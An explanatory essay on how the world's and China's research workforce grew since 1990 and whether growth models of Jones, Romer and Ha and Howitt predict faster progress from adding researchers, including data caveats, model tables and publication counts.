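# The growth of China's and the world's research workforce since 1990 as a test of adding researchers

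## How many researchers the world added after 1990

Researchers are people whose job is to create new knowledge, in universities, public laboratories and companies. Around 1990, a few rich countries and Russia employed most of them. Since then, the number of researchers has grown about sixfold in China and more than tripled in India, and the world total has risen from roughly 4 million to about 12 million.

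Growth economists want to know whether progress rises with the number of researchers because, in many of their models, long-run income growth comes from new ideas, which people have to find. Governments care because they pay for science. The question also matters for predicting future growth. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) names the rise of Chinese and Indian research and the automation of research as two things that could keep growth from slowing. The years since 1990 offer a larger test than any earlier period. Between 2007 and 2023 alone, the world added about 5.6 million researchers, nearly as many as it had in 2007.

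Progress can mean advancing the frontier, which is the best knowledge and technology in use anywhere. It can also mean what economists call catch-up, in which a country behind the frontier grows, sometimes for decades, by adopting what others have already worked out. A Chinese engineer who learns to make a bearing that a German firm already sells adds to Chinese output but does not advance the frontier. Economists usually measure ideas by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. If a country uses 2 percent more workers and 2 percent more machines and produces 3 percent more, its TFP has risen by 1 percent. Research productivity is proportional progress per unit of research effort. If TFP grows by 1 percent a year with a million researchers and still by 1 percent a year with two million, research productivity has halved. Growth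 theorists write the link between researchers, existing knowledge and new ideas as an equation called the idea production function.

### Who counts as a researcher

Statistical agencies count researchers in full-time equivalents (FTE). UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science, calculates these by dividing the hours people spend on research by the hours in a normal working year, according to Our World in Data. A professor who splits her time evenly between teaching and research therefore counts as half a researcher. In 2018, about 6.571 million people in China took part in research and development, but their work amounted to 4.381 million person-years, according to official figures in CSET's *Analysis of the State of Chinese R&D Personnel Development in 2018*.

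Those 4.381 million included technicians and support staff, whom statisticians group with researchers as R&D personnel. Researchers are the people who design and oversee the work. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sets the standards for research statistics. OECD (2026) puts researchers at 68 percent of R&D personnel on average, with 88 percent in Sweden, 55 percent in Switzerland and 42 percent in China, the only economy in its database below half.

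The size of China's lead over the United States therefore depends on whether a headline counts all R&D personnel or only researchers. In 2022 China had 6.354 million R&D personnel, according to Xinhua's *China leads world in full-time equivalent of R&D personnel* (2023), and 2.64 million researchers. The United States had 2.73 million personnel and 1.68 million researchers, according to the OECD figures in *R&D personnel in selected EU and OECD countries*, compiled by the German research ministry (BMFTR). China's lead was thus 2.3 to 1 in personnel and 1.6 to 1 in researchers.

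Where counts of researchers are missing or poor, economists estimate an "effective number of researchers" by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers. This method reaches back further than the surveys (Jones plots the American series from the 1930s) and gives more weight to better-paid people, but it also counts spending on equipment as if it were spending on researchers. For recent years the two approaches give roughly the same growth. World research spending rose by 4.9 percent a year after inflation between 2015 and 2023, and the number of researchers by 4.4 percent, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Growth of half a percent a year in the real wages of skilled workers would account for the difference.

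Where data on both people and funding exist, there is some reason to prefer the data on people. Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021), in *How many researchers are there in the world?*, assembled data on 105 countries and found that R&D personnel explained the output of papers and patents better than funding did. They also found that the counts rest on limited data. UNESCO based its figure of 7.8 million researchers in 2013 on reports from employers in the G20 countries, although universities in more than 160 countries award doctorates. When Ayan and colleagues wrote, the international databases were still extrapolating the American total from data about twenty years old, and the OECD had official figures for all American sectors only from 2022. The count for the United States, which had the most researchers in 1991, was therefore an estimate for most of the period since 1990.

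### The counts

The number of researchers in China rose from 471,400 in 1991 to 2.64 million in 2022, according to the OECD series republished in CEIC's *China Number of Researchers and Personnel on Research and Development*. In the same series, researchers per thousand employed people rose from 3.6 in 2022 to 4.05 in 2023, which implies about 3 million researchers in 2023. The National Science Foundation's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2008* gives a figure of 695,000 for 2000.

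The 2013 column comes from UNESCO's total and country shares, which CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work* summarises. The early American entries are projected back from the 2019 count at the growth rates Jones reports. The same method gives 1.3 million for 2013, which matches the figure implied by UNESCO's share, so the projection looks sound. The early world entries are rougher because they are projected back from UNESCO's 2007 total at Jones's rates for the OECD, China and Russia, which assumes that the number of researchers in other countries grew at the same pace.

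| Researchers, millions (FTE) | 1991 | 2000 | 2013 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.49 | about 3.0 (2023) |
| India | about 0.15 (1996) | about 0.12 | 0.28 (2015) | 0.51 (2024) |
| South Korea | – | – | about 0.38 (2017) | 0.49 (2023) |
| United States | about 0.7 | about 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.68 (2022) |
| European Union | – | – | 1.73 | part of 4.9 for Europe and Northern America (2023) |
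| Japan | – | – | 0.66 | 0.70 (2023) |
| World | about 4 | about 5 | 7.8 | about 12.0 (2023) |

China's research workforce grew unusually fast, at about 6 percent a year for three decades, but unevenly. The number of researchers fell by 17.5 percent in 1998 and rose by 20.8 percent in 2005.

India's growth came later, after a decline in the late 1990s. Researchers per million people fell from 152 in 1996 to 110 in 2000, according to the UNESCO series reproduced in IndexMundi's *India*. The rate then rose to 218 in 2015 and 255 in 2017, according to *Research and Development Statistics at a Glance 2019-20* from India's Department of Science and Technology. The sector counts in India Science and Technology's *Full Time Equivalent of Manpower Employed in Research and Development Establishments* add up to about 283,000 researchers in April 2015. Nine years later India had 507,000, or 354 per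 million, according to the department's *Research & Development Statistics at a Glance 2025-26* (2026).

Some of India's latest rise may reflect better counting. The number of researchers per million people grew by 35 percent in three years, while women's share of researchers rose from 18.6 to 29 percent. The number of women researchers would therefore have more than doubled, which hiring alone seems unlikely to explain. Even after this rise, India's density of researchers is less than a quarter of the world average. At the density of East and South-East Asia (2,100 per million), India would have about as many researchers as China has now.

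Growth varied among the richer countries. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of researchers grew by 3.3 percent a year in South Korea, 2.6 percent in Germany and 0.6 percent in Japan. South Korea already had one of the highest densities of researchers in the world. Japan's share of the world's researchers fell from 10.7 percent in 2007 to 8.5 percent in 2013, and is now about 6 percent.

According to UN figures, the world gained about 3.5 million researchers between 2015 and 2023. Half of them were in East and South-East Asia, where the count grew by 5.7 percent a year. Europe and Northern America accounted for a little under 30 percent, with growth of 2.9 percent a year. The remaining fifth came from everywhere else, where the count grew by about 5.3 percent a year. Northern Africa and Western Asia went from 788 to 1,200 researchers per million people and Latin America from 546 to 668, while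 Sub-Saharan Africa had 88. China accounts for the largest part of the expansion, but much of it took place elsewhere.

China's research spending has grown along with its research workforce. China spent 3.63 trillion yuan on research in 2024, or 2.69 percent of its GDP, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024*. The communiqué's figure of 480,000 yuan per person-year implies about 7.6 million R&D personnel. According to Global Times (2026), a state newspaper, the bureau reported spending of 3.93 trillion yuan for 2025, or 2.8 percent of GDP, after average growth of 10 percent a year since 2021.

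By the OECD's estimate, China overtook the United States in research spending in 2024, with $1.03 trillion against $1.01 trillion (Hourihan, *It's Official*). China's figure would be much lower at market exchange rates, but the OECD converts at purchasing power parity because a yuan buys more laboratory work in China than its exchange rate suggests. In the same year, research spending grew by 2.6 percent across the OECD, 3.4 percent in the United States and 0.4 percent in the European Union (OECD, 2026).

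In 2025 about 81 percent of China's research and development spending went to experimental development, the stage at which engineers turn knowledge into products and processes, and 7 percent went to basic research. Companies spent 77 percent of the total. Development work can push the frontier, but it is also the kind of work that catch-up naturally involves, and the spending figures do not separate the two.

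### Why the world total did not jump

Jones used OECD data on full-time equivalents to compare the growth of research employment in three groups. In the United States, it grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD as a whole, the rate fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. When Jones added China and Russia to the OECD as a stand-in for the world, the slowdown nearly vanished, with growth of 3.2 percent a year from 1991 to 2003 and 3.0 percent a year from 2003 to 2018.

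China's entry largely made up for weaker growth in the countries that had done most of the research before. In Jones's series, the total kept growing at about 3 percent a year, rather than surging as the Chinese figures alone would suggest, and was about 2.3 times as large in 2018 as in 1991. The OECD's first period starts in 1981 and the wider group's in 1991, so part of the OECD's apparent slowdown may come from fast growth in the 1980s. This difference does not affect the wider group's own record of steady growth.

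The pattern holds for rich countries in later data. The UN's figure of 2.9 percent a year for Europe and Northern America between 2015 and 2023 is close to Jones's 2.8 percent for the OECD. Growth in the United States was faster, at 4.6 percent a year between 2019 and 2022, though that period includes the switch from the OECD's estimate to official data.

The world's research workforce has grown faster since about 2018. UNESCO's total rose by 21 percent from 2007 to 2013, or 3.2 percent a year, and by 13.7 percent from 2014 to 2018, or 3.3 percent a year, according to UN News' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science*. The newer figure of 4.4 percent a year for 2015 to 2023 implies growth of about 5 percent a year after 2018. Revisions between editions may account for part of the increase, but the Chinese count did grow by more than 9 percent a year between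 2020 and 2023. Steady growth therefore describes the world total well up to about 2018 and less well since. The acceleration is too recent for any effects to show up in most measures of progress.

### The break in China's series

China's count of researchers fell between 2008 and 2009, during a long research boom, because the definition changed. The notes to the OECD series in CEIC describe the change. The OECD's Frascati Manual defines researchers by the work they do. Until 2008 only China's independent research institutions used that definition, while companies and universities reported "scientists and engineers", an older UNESCO category. From 2009 all of them used the Frascati definition. The survey also covered more companies and government bodies that year, which raised the count and hid part of the drop.

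Government institutes had mostly used the stricter definition all along, so relabelling should not have changed their ratio of researchers to R&D personnel, which was 71 percent in both 1998 and 2022. In companies, the ratio fell from 61 percent in 1991 to 31 percent in 2022. Some of that fall may be real, since firms that scale up product development hire many technicians, but the contrast with government institutes makes it look a lot like relabelling.

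According to published figures, the number of researchers in China grew by 5.7 percent a year between 1991 and 2022. R&D personnel, whose definition did not change in the same way, grew by 7.5 percent a year. Researchers' share of R&D personnel fell from 70 to 42 percent. If the change in definition caused that whole fall, the published rate understates the true growth in researchers by 1.8 percentage points a year. This is an upper limit, because wider survey coverage also inflated the growth in personnel.

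The change in definition has a stronger effect on growth after 2003. The National Science Foundation gives 862,000 researchers in China for 2003 under the old definition, but the count might have been as low as 510,000 under the new one. In that case, the number of researchers would have grown about 9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022, compared with 6 percent in the published numbers.

The same correction changes Jones's world series only slightly. His series probably covered about 5 million researchers in 2003, given that the whole world had 6.4 million in 2007. Removing up to 350,000 Chinese researchers from the 2003 count raises the growth rate for 2003 to 2018 from 3.0 percent to at most 3.5 percent.

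Two other problems with the data overstate growth in the earlier period. Before 2000, the Chinese company figures covered only large and medium-sized firms, so part of the growth up to 2003 comes from adding smaller firms to the survey. Jones also lacked Russian data for 1991 to 1993 and used the 1994 value for those years. Russian research employment was falling at the time, so this makes the starting level too low. After all of these corrections, the world's research workforce probably grew somewhat faster after 2003 than before, but the acceleration was mild and far short of the sixfold rise in China.

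Doubts about the Chinese numbers continued after 2009. In 2023 the OECD withdrew the Chinese figures for 2019 and 2020 and withheld those for 2021 while it made enquiries (*Information note on R&D data on China*, 2023). Chinese officials then confirmed errors in the company data they had submitted, and the OECD resumed publication that September with the national spending totals unchanged. However, UNESCO found that China passed the United States in number of researchers in 2011 even after a downward adjustment, according to Bournemouth University's summary of the findings. These corrections leave the broad trend intact, but the data are probably too uncertain to support a claim that depends on one or two percentage points of Chinese growth.

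### What a clean experiment would need

A clean test of adding researchers would have a known increase in their number, a comparison group without that increase, and an agreed way to measure the outcome.

China's research workforce grew between sixfold and tenfold, depending on how one treats the definitions. The world's grew about threefold, and most of that growth would have happened without China. If China had stayed at its 1991 level, the world would have had about 9.5 million researchers in 2023 instead of 12 million. Three decades of Chinese hiring therefore raised the world total by about a quarter, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. The effect of such a small increase would be hard to detect in something as noisy as productivity growth.

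The effective increase in researchers also depends on how much of the Chinese work was aimed at the frontier. For this reason, Jones calls it "unclear how to properly weight Chinese research efforts" and bases his conclusions about slowing growth on the American and OECD numbers alone. Giving Chinese researchers a weight of zero in the 1990s and close to one today produces a sharper rise than the raw totals show, because it leaves them out of the starting count but includes them almost fully today.

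This test has no comparison group. Ideas cross borders, so a country that hires no extra researchers still benefits from what others discover. As Jones points out, nobody thinks Luxembourg or Singapore grows only because of ideas from its own laboratories. Comparing China with a country that did not expand its research workforce can reveal something about catch-up growth, but both countries draw on the same world stock of ideas, and we cannot observe what would have happened if China had stayed out of research. China and South Korea also hired researchers as they grew richer, so researcher numbers and incomes would have risen together even if research did nothing for growth.

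There are many ways to measure research outcomes, but none exactly measures new knowledge at the frontier. Papers and patents are easy to count but also easy to inflate. Citations depend on who reads whom. TFP comes closest to what economists mean by progress, but it also rises when workers move out of badly run firms, and Jones attributes more than 15 percent of recent American growth to better allocation of that kind. China's catch-up was so large that its domestic TFP is a poor guide to progress at the frontier, where the added researchers are only one influence among many.

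## What growth theory predicts when researchers are added

Whether the extra researchers of the past three decades should have sped up progress depends on how people and existing knowledge combine to produce new ideas. Economists have three main families of models, which start from nearly the same equation. In the first, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. In the second, it raises growth temporarily and the level of income permanently. In the third, researchers added in step with population growth spread out over more products and leave the growth rate unchanged.

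### The idea production function

Jones writes the idea production function as

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make the economy, and R is the number of researchers. The left side is the growth rate of A, so it equals 1 percent if A rises from 100 to 101 in a year.

The exponent λ, called the duplication parameter, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work. Two laboratories trying to find the same molecule produce only one discovery, so doubling the number of researchers may less than double the rate of discovery. If λ is 1, there is no duplication, and doubling the number of researchers doubles growth at that moment. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies growth by about 1.4.

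The exponent β is the difficulty parameter. If β is 0, a given number of researchers can raise productivity by 1 percent as easily today as a century ago. If β is 3, the same researchers produce an eighth as much proportional growth once A has doubled. Jones also writes the equation for absolute rather than percentage additions to knowledge. In that form, a β below 1 means that past discoveries make the next unit of knowledge easier to find, and a β above 1 means that even fixed-size additions get harder.

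Growth settles at a steady rate when the two terms on the right change at offsetting speeds. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of ideas. For their ratio to stay constant, these must be equal, which gives

steady growth of ideas = (λ/β) × growth of researchers

If the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3, ideas grow by 1 percent a year. The next year there are 3 percent more researchers, but the problems are also 3 percent harder, so ideas grow by 1 percent again. In this model, ideas grow at a steady rate as long as the research workforce keeps growing at 3 percent a year, roughly the pace of Jones's world series since 1991. If the workforce stopped growing, the growth of ideas would gradually slow towards zero.

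Any number of people can use an idea at once, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person. A million workers need a million computers, for example, but can all use one spreadsheet program design. Jones summarises the effect of researchers on income in the parameter γ, the long-run percentage rise in income per person from 1 percent more researchers. If 1 percent more ideas raise output per person by 1 percent, γ equals λ/β. His benchmark value for γ is 1/3.

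### Three predictions for a larger workforce

In the models of around 1990, β is 0, so growth depends only on the number of researchers and is proportional to it when λ is 1. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer 1989), published in a journal the following year, contains the best-known of these models. In it, the stock of human capital, meaning skills and training, sets the growth rate, and joining the world market raises that rate. Romer did not claim that a large population is enough for growth. After 1990, China combined mass university education with open trade, which is close to the case in which such a model predicts faster growth.

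Jones objected in 1995 that the number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, while the growth rate of productivity had not risen. Few economists now defend strict proportionality between the number of researchers and the growth rate, and later models revise it in one of two ways.

Jones's own solution was to let β be greater than 0, which gives the class of models known as semi-endogenous growth. In these models, a one-time doubling of the workforce raises growth at first, but the extra ideas make further progress harder, so growth falls back to its old rate. The economy ends up on a higher path (26 percent higher if γ is 1/3). Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect. The number of researchers can't grow faster than the population forever, because researchers can't outnumber the population. Jones calculates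 that with population growth of 1 percent a year, income per person would eventually grow by only 0.3 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent that Americans are used to.

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, whose results Jones summarises, found that steady progress took more and more researchers in nearly every case they studied, which is evidence for a positive β. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew a steady 35 percent a year from the early 1970s, while research effort on chips rose 18-fold, or about 6 percent a year. If λ is 1, the steady-growth formula gives a β of 6/35, or roughly 0.2. The same method gives a β of 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and about 3 for the American economy as a whole.

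The other repair keeps β at 0 and adds a new quantity, the number of products that researchers are trying to improve. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, call this Schumpeterian theory, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. A larger population contains more people who can start a firm with a new product, so the number of products grows with the population. If 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, each product gets 10. If both numbers double, each product still gets 10 and improves at the same rate as before. Growth therefore depends on the share of people or of GDP that goes into research. A country that raises this share grows faster permanently, which never happens in Jones's model.

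In this theory, adding researchers raises the growth rate only if their number grows faster than the population. The number of researchers worldwide tripled between 1991 and 2023 while the population grew by half, so their share of the population roughly doubled. If the theory applies to the world as a whole and headcount is the right measure of research effort, the growth rate should also have doubled when λ is 1, or risen by about 40 percent when λ is 0.5. Ha and Howitt did not test the theory on the world, and they relied most on the US ratio of research spending to GDP.

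### The dispute over the postwar data

Ha and Howitt compared the two repaired theories on American data from 1950 to 2000. In Jones's theory, steady productivity growth requires steady growth in the number of researchers. Productivity growth averaged 1.4 percent a year and had no trend, but the growth rate of researchers in five leading economies (the United States, Japan, Germany, France and Britain) fell by more than two-thirds. Under the dilution theory, the share of GDP spent on research should be roughly constant. In the United States it stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent from 1957 to 2000.

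Ha and Howitt tested whether the number of researchers and the level of productivity stay tied together over time, as Jones's equation implies, and found no sign that they do. Research spending and GDP did stay tied together. They also fitted both theories to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity up to 2000, using the actual later figures for research. The average error of Jones's theory was nearly twice as large as the other theory's, because it kept predicting a slowdown while growth was picking up. Within the period used for fitting, though, neither theory did much better than a straight line.

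Ha and Howitt's result depends partly on what counts as research. Space and defence work grew very fast in the 1950s and early 1960s. When they excluded it, the slowdown in the growth of the number of American researchers became small and statistically insignificant, and the share of GDP going to civilian research rose steadily. Both changes favour Jones, but the forecasts and most of the long-run tests still favoured the dilution theory. Ha and Howitt preferred to include military and space work because it made up over half of all research in some years and much of the computer and aircraft industries grew out of it. That is a fair argument, but it means the clearest part of their case depends on counting Cold War military and space research.

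Jones has two replies to the dilution theory. First, it works only if β is exactly 0 and the number of products grows exactly in proportion to population. If products lag behind population even slightly, growth accelerates without limit, and if ideas get even slightly harder to find, growth cannot last without more researchers. He calls this a double knife-edge. Second, if dilution were the whole story, research on any one product line would be roughly constant and its progress steady, but he points to studies of single technologies, which found that research on chips rose 18-fold to keep progress steady.

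Ha and Howitt reply to the first point that a theory with exact values is easier to refute, and that theirs survived, whereas Jones can always say that slow adjustment is hiding the long-run pattern. If the adjustment takes more than half a century, they argue, nobody can test his long-run prediction and it has little use for policy. They also cite Laincz and Peretto, who found support for a stable amount of research per product line, using research staff per business establishment as a stand-in. Unlike the evidence on chips, which covers one industry, this evidence covers the whole economy, but its measure of products is crude by comparison. Ha and Howitt wrote that "None of these tests is decisive", and pointed to the small number of observations.

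Productivity growth did slow after their data ended. In American private business it averaged 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.6 percent from 2003 to 2022, according to Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*. The slowdown is hard to reconcile with the dilution theory, because the share of American GDP invested in research, software and other intellectual property has kept rising, to more than 6 percent.

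The slowdown in productivity supports Jones's theory, however, only to the extent that Chinese researchers were not working at the frontier. In his model, the weaker growth of OECD research employment after 2003 should eventually slow income growth by the same proportion, 32 percent. But if researchers in China and Russia are counted fully, that weakening nearly vanishes and the model predicts almost no change. The timing does not fit well either. With β at 3, the remaining gap in his equation closes by about 3 percent each year, so a change in hiring in 2003 would have had only about a third of its effect by 2018.

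*New results and a model of scale effects on growth* (Luintel and Pourpourides, 2026) relates each country's growth to its number of research workers and its spending on research equipment. It uses the two together because researcher numbers trend upward while growth rates do not, so regressing one on the other can produce a false relationship. More research went with faster growth in 26 emerging economies between 1988 and 2016, but not in 19 OECD countries.

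Luintel and Pourpourides explain the difference with a version of Jones's model in which the effect of scale is strong while a country is still building up its knowledge and fades as the country matures. But a country's growth includes catch-up, so the result is weak evidence about growth at the frontier. The result also depends on China and India. Without them, the estimated effect of research workers on income growth fell by about two thirds and became smaller than its standard error. The effect of scale that remained must have come mainly from spending on equipment.

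### Why steady growth reveals only a ratio

Even if Jones's equation is right, decades of steady growth cannot identify λ and β separately, because they affect the steady growth rate only through their ratio, λ/β. If researchers grow by 3 percent and ideas by 1 percent, the ratio is 1/3. That is consistent with λ = 1 and β = 3, where researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas quickly get harder to find. It is also consistent with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.5, where much of the effort overlaps and ideas get harder to find half as fast.

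A sudden change in the workforce would distinguish the two worlds. The table shows both after the number of researchers jumps tenfold overnight and then goes on growing by 3 percent a year. The figures come from the solution to the equation in Jones's appendix.

| After a tenfold jump in researchers | λ = 1, β = 3 | λ = 0.5, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Idea growth before the jump | 1% a year | 1% a year |
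| Idea growth just after it | 10% a year | 3.2% a year |
| Ideas relative to the old path, 10 years on | 1.49 | 1.19 |
| 50 years on | 2.00 | 1.66 |
| Eventually | 2.15 | 2.15 |

Both worlds end at the same level, because the long-run gain is 10^(λ/β) and λ/β is 1/3 in each, but they take very different paths to get there. λ is the parameter that matters most for the next decade, and it can't be inferred from steady growth.

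Ha and Howitt's estimates show how weakly the data constrain λ and β. Their best fit of Jones's equation to the American record had λ at 1, the highest value they allowed, and β at about 6. When they required the curve to pass through the actual productivity levels of 1953 and 2000, the best fit had λ at 0.07 and β at 0. The second curve fitted worse, with a standard error of 5.63 against 4.35, but the same requirement also worsened the fit of a straight line, from 4.67 to 5.66.

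Jones himself raises a second identification problem. He estimates that new ideas contributed about 1 percentage point a year to American growth. To calculate γ from that, he needs to know how fast research effort grew, but he suspects that the official counts miss a lot of it, such as the work of starting a new firm. It is also unclear how much German, Japanese or Chinese research to include. He therefore assumes that γ is 1/3 and that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year, which implies that the share of people in research grew by 2 percent a year and the number of researchers by 3 percent. This agrees with his world series after 1991, but that series starts four decades later than the growth he is explaining.

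Other methods give larger values. Jones cites estimates of 0.7 to 1.3 from European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920, and of 0.89 from the settlement of East Germans in West Germany after the Second World War. He suggests that these may be too high for his purpose, because regions that received more people may have gained partly at the expense of other regions. The estimates also fit the aggregate record poorly, since with γ at 0.89, researchers growing by 3 percent a year would eventually produce growth of 2.7 percent a year from ideas alone.

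### How long the burst lasts

How quickly growth returns to its steady rate after a jump depends on β. Jones gives a formula for the half-life, the number of years until the growth rate has moved halfway back. In the formula, g is the steady growth rate of ideas and g₀ is the rate just after the jump.

half-life = (1 / (β × g)) × ln((g₀ + g) / g₀)

To derive it, Jones first solves the equation for the stock of ideas. The stock depends only on its starting value and the total research done since, adjusted for duplication. He then puts this solution back into the idea production function to get the growth rate in every year, and finds the year in which that rate is midway between g₀ and g. His table sets g at 1 percent, roughly the American average for the past half century.

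| β | Half-life from 2% growth | Half-life from 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 203 years | 112 years |
| 1 | 41 years | 22 years |
| 3 | 14 years | 7 years |
| 5 | 8 years | 4 years |

If β has the value for computer chips, a burst of extra growth would last for generations, and nobody could tell Jones's prediction from Romer's within a lifetime. With the value for the whole economy, most of the burst would be over in a couple of decades. In the tenfold example, the burst's half-life is about 3 years when β is 3 and 18 years when β is 1.5.

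The half-life applies to the growth rate, and the gain in knowledge takes longer to arrive. Half of the eventual proportional gain from the tenfold jump arrives in about 9 years when β is 3 and about 30 years when β is 1.5. Much of the effect of the researchers China added in the 2010s would therefore be still to come.

### Finding new talent in China and India

Jones applies the model to a possible future increase in the number of researchers. Only one or two people in every thousand worldwide work in research, and China and India each have as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. He asks how many potential inventors the world has missed because they lacked schooling or opportunity, and imagines the number of researchers rising by a factor of 3 or even 7 as these countries develop.

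At γ = 1/3, tripling the number of researchers would eventually make income per person 3^(1/3), or 1.44, times as high, and a sevenfold increase would make it 1.91 times as high. If half of either gain arrived over a century, growth would be 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year faster during that time. Either gain would be worth a lot of money, though it is far less than proportional to the increase in researchers.

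The projected sevenfold rise over a century works out to about 2 percent a year, slower than the world's growth rate of roughly 3 percent since 1991. Jones presents it as a force that could offset part of the slowdown he expects from an ageing and eventually shrinking population.

The result is sensitive to γ. With the German study's value of 0.89, three times as many researchers would multiply income by 2.7, and seven times as many would multiply it by 5.7.

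### What China's researchers should have added since 2000

The same equation predicts the size of the effect to look for in the rest of the evidence. The world had about 5 million researchers in 2000, including 0.7 million in China, and about 12 million in 2023, including 3 million in China. The comparison is with a world in which China's count stayed at 0.7 million and every other country hired as it did. The calculation assumes that ideas were growing by 1 percent a year in 2000, that λ is 1 and β is 3, and that the numbers of researchers in China and elsewhere both grew smoothly from 2000 to 2023.

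The prediction depends on how much a Chinese researcher counts towards the frontier. In the last row of the table, this weight rises evenly from zero in 2000 to full in 2023, which is probably the most realistic pattern. The row compares this with a case with no Chinese research at the frontier.

| Weight on Chinese researchers | Extra idea growth, average 2000–2023 (percentage points a year) | Extra idea growth in 2023 (percentage points) | Extra ideas by 2023 | Eventual gain |
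|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.09 | 0.16 | 2.0% | 7% |
| Half | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.1% | 4% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising from none to full | 0.11 | 0.25 | 2.5% | 10% |

These are small numbers for a country that more than quadrupled its research workforce. China's extra researchers made the 2023 world total about 24 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, and the cube root of 1.24 is only 1.07, a gain of about 7 percent. Less than a third of that gain had arrived by 2023, because China did much of its hiring recently.

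More duplication makes the effect even smaller. With λ at 0.5 and β at 1.5, full weight gives 0.05 percentage points a year and half weight gives 0.03. Even if ideas are easier to find, with β at 0 (the proportional case), full weight gives an average of only 0.18 points a year, because the effect over the first two decades depends mostly on λ and the number of people.

This effect is too small to detect in productivity data. Suppose that annual productivity growth fluctuates around its average by 1.5 percentage points, independently each year. The standard error of a 23-year average is then about 0.3 points, more than three times the effect at full weight. Distinguishing 0.09 points from zero with the usual confidence would take more than a thousand years of data, even if we knew how fast productivity would have grown without China. Nobody knows that rate, and other changes in growth are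 larger than the effect. Jones's allowance for better allocation of workers, which he describes as very uncertain, is 0.3 points a year, and the American slowdown after 2003 was about 0.5 points.

If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, the worldwide increase in researchers would have raised it from 1 percent a year in 2000 to 2.4 percent in 2023, a change that would be hard to miss. Under Jones's equation, with every researcher counted fully, growth would have risen only to about 1.15 percent. Productivity data can therefore test the claim that growth rises in proportion to researchers, but they cannot measure China's contribution if the semi-endogenous account is correct. Measuring that contribution requires evidence on what the researchers publish, who uses it and what the firms that hired them got in return.

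## Whether the number of papers rose with the number of researchers

Papers are the easiest research output to compare with the number of researchers, because researchers publish many of their findings as journal articles and conference papers, which commercial databases index by author, address and year.

*Growth of global science* (Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros, 2026) compares the number of papers with the number of researchers from 2000 to 2021. It counts papers in the Web of Science, an index of selected journals and conference proceedings, and researchers (in full-time equivalents) at universities and other higher education institutions in 47 countries. The number of papers roughly tripled, growing by 5.5 percent a year, while the number of researchers about doubled. Papers per researcher rose from 2.0 to 3.3, but this growth levelled off after 2015.

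### Why papers per researcher is a rough ratio

The papers in this ratio come from every country and every kind of employer, but the researchers are only those in higher education in the 47 countries. A paper by a hospital doctor or a government laboratory therefore raises the ratio without adding to the researcher count.

The geographical mismatch is small because the 47 countries produce more than 90 percent of the world's papers. Even if their share had fallen from 100 percent in 2000 to 90 percent in 2021, their papers per researcher would still have risen by 49 percent. The mismatch between sectors is harder to bound. Tijssen and colleagues argue that universities write a large majority of the papers, but if hospitals and government institutes increased their output faster than universities did, the ratio overstates the rise. This might also explain Fanelli and Larivière's finding, which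 they cite, that individual authors do not publish at a higher rate than they used to. Both results can hold if more people outside the university count have started writing papers.

The Web of Science and Scopus databases have both kept expanding their coverage, according to the *Technical Appendix* (2026) from NCSES, the statistics office of the US National Science Foundation. When a database adds an existing journal, the paper count rises although nobody did any more research. Scopus also requires an English title and abstract, so a Chinese chemist who moves from a Chinese-language journal to an English one can add a paper to the world total without doing any more work. Wider coverage could explain the whole 65 percent only if the Web of Science in 2000 missed about 40 percent of the papers that its 2021 selection would have included. That seems unlikely for the world as a whole but is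 easier to believe for China, where many scientists used to publish in Chinese.

Money explains the rise better than headcount does. Spending on research in higher education also tripled, and papers per unit of spending have fluctuated around the same level since 2003. In China, university research spending grew by 14.9 percent a year from 2000, papers by 15 percent and researchers by 6 percent. Over 21 years, spending grew roughly 18-fold, papers 19-fold and researchers 3.4-fold. Each Chinese researcher had much more money, so it is hard to say how many of the extra papers are due to the extra people.

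Dividing all papers by all researchers, in companies as well as universities, removes the mismatch between sectors. This table uses the researcher counts given earlier and paper counts from Scopus, published in NCSES's *Publication Output by Geography and Scientific Field* and *Discovery* (2026).

| | Period | Researchers multiplied by | Papers multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2007–2023 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
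| China | 2003–2022 | 3.1 to 5.2 | 10.1 |
| India | 2015–2024 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| United States | 2003–2022 | about 1.6 | 1.3 |

Worldwide, the number of papers grew only slightly faster than the number of researchers, from 0.26 to 0.27 papers per researcher in 16 years. Papers grew much faster than researchers in China and India, but more slowly than researchers in the United States, where much of the added research was in companies, which have less reason to publish. China's figure is a range because its definition of a researcher changed in 2009, and the American starting count is an estimate.

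### National shares

NCSES uses fractional counting, which splits credit for a paper among countries by their share of its authors. A paper with two authors in China and one in the United States counts as two thirds of a paper for China and one third for the United States.

| Share of world papers, percent | 2002 | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6.5 | 16.1 | 19.1 | 30.6 |
| India | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
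| United States | 27.8 | 21.3 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
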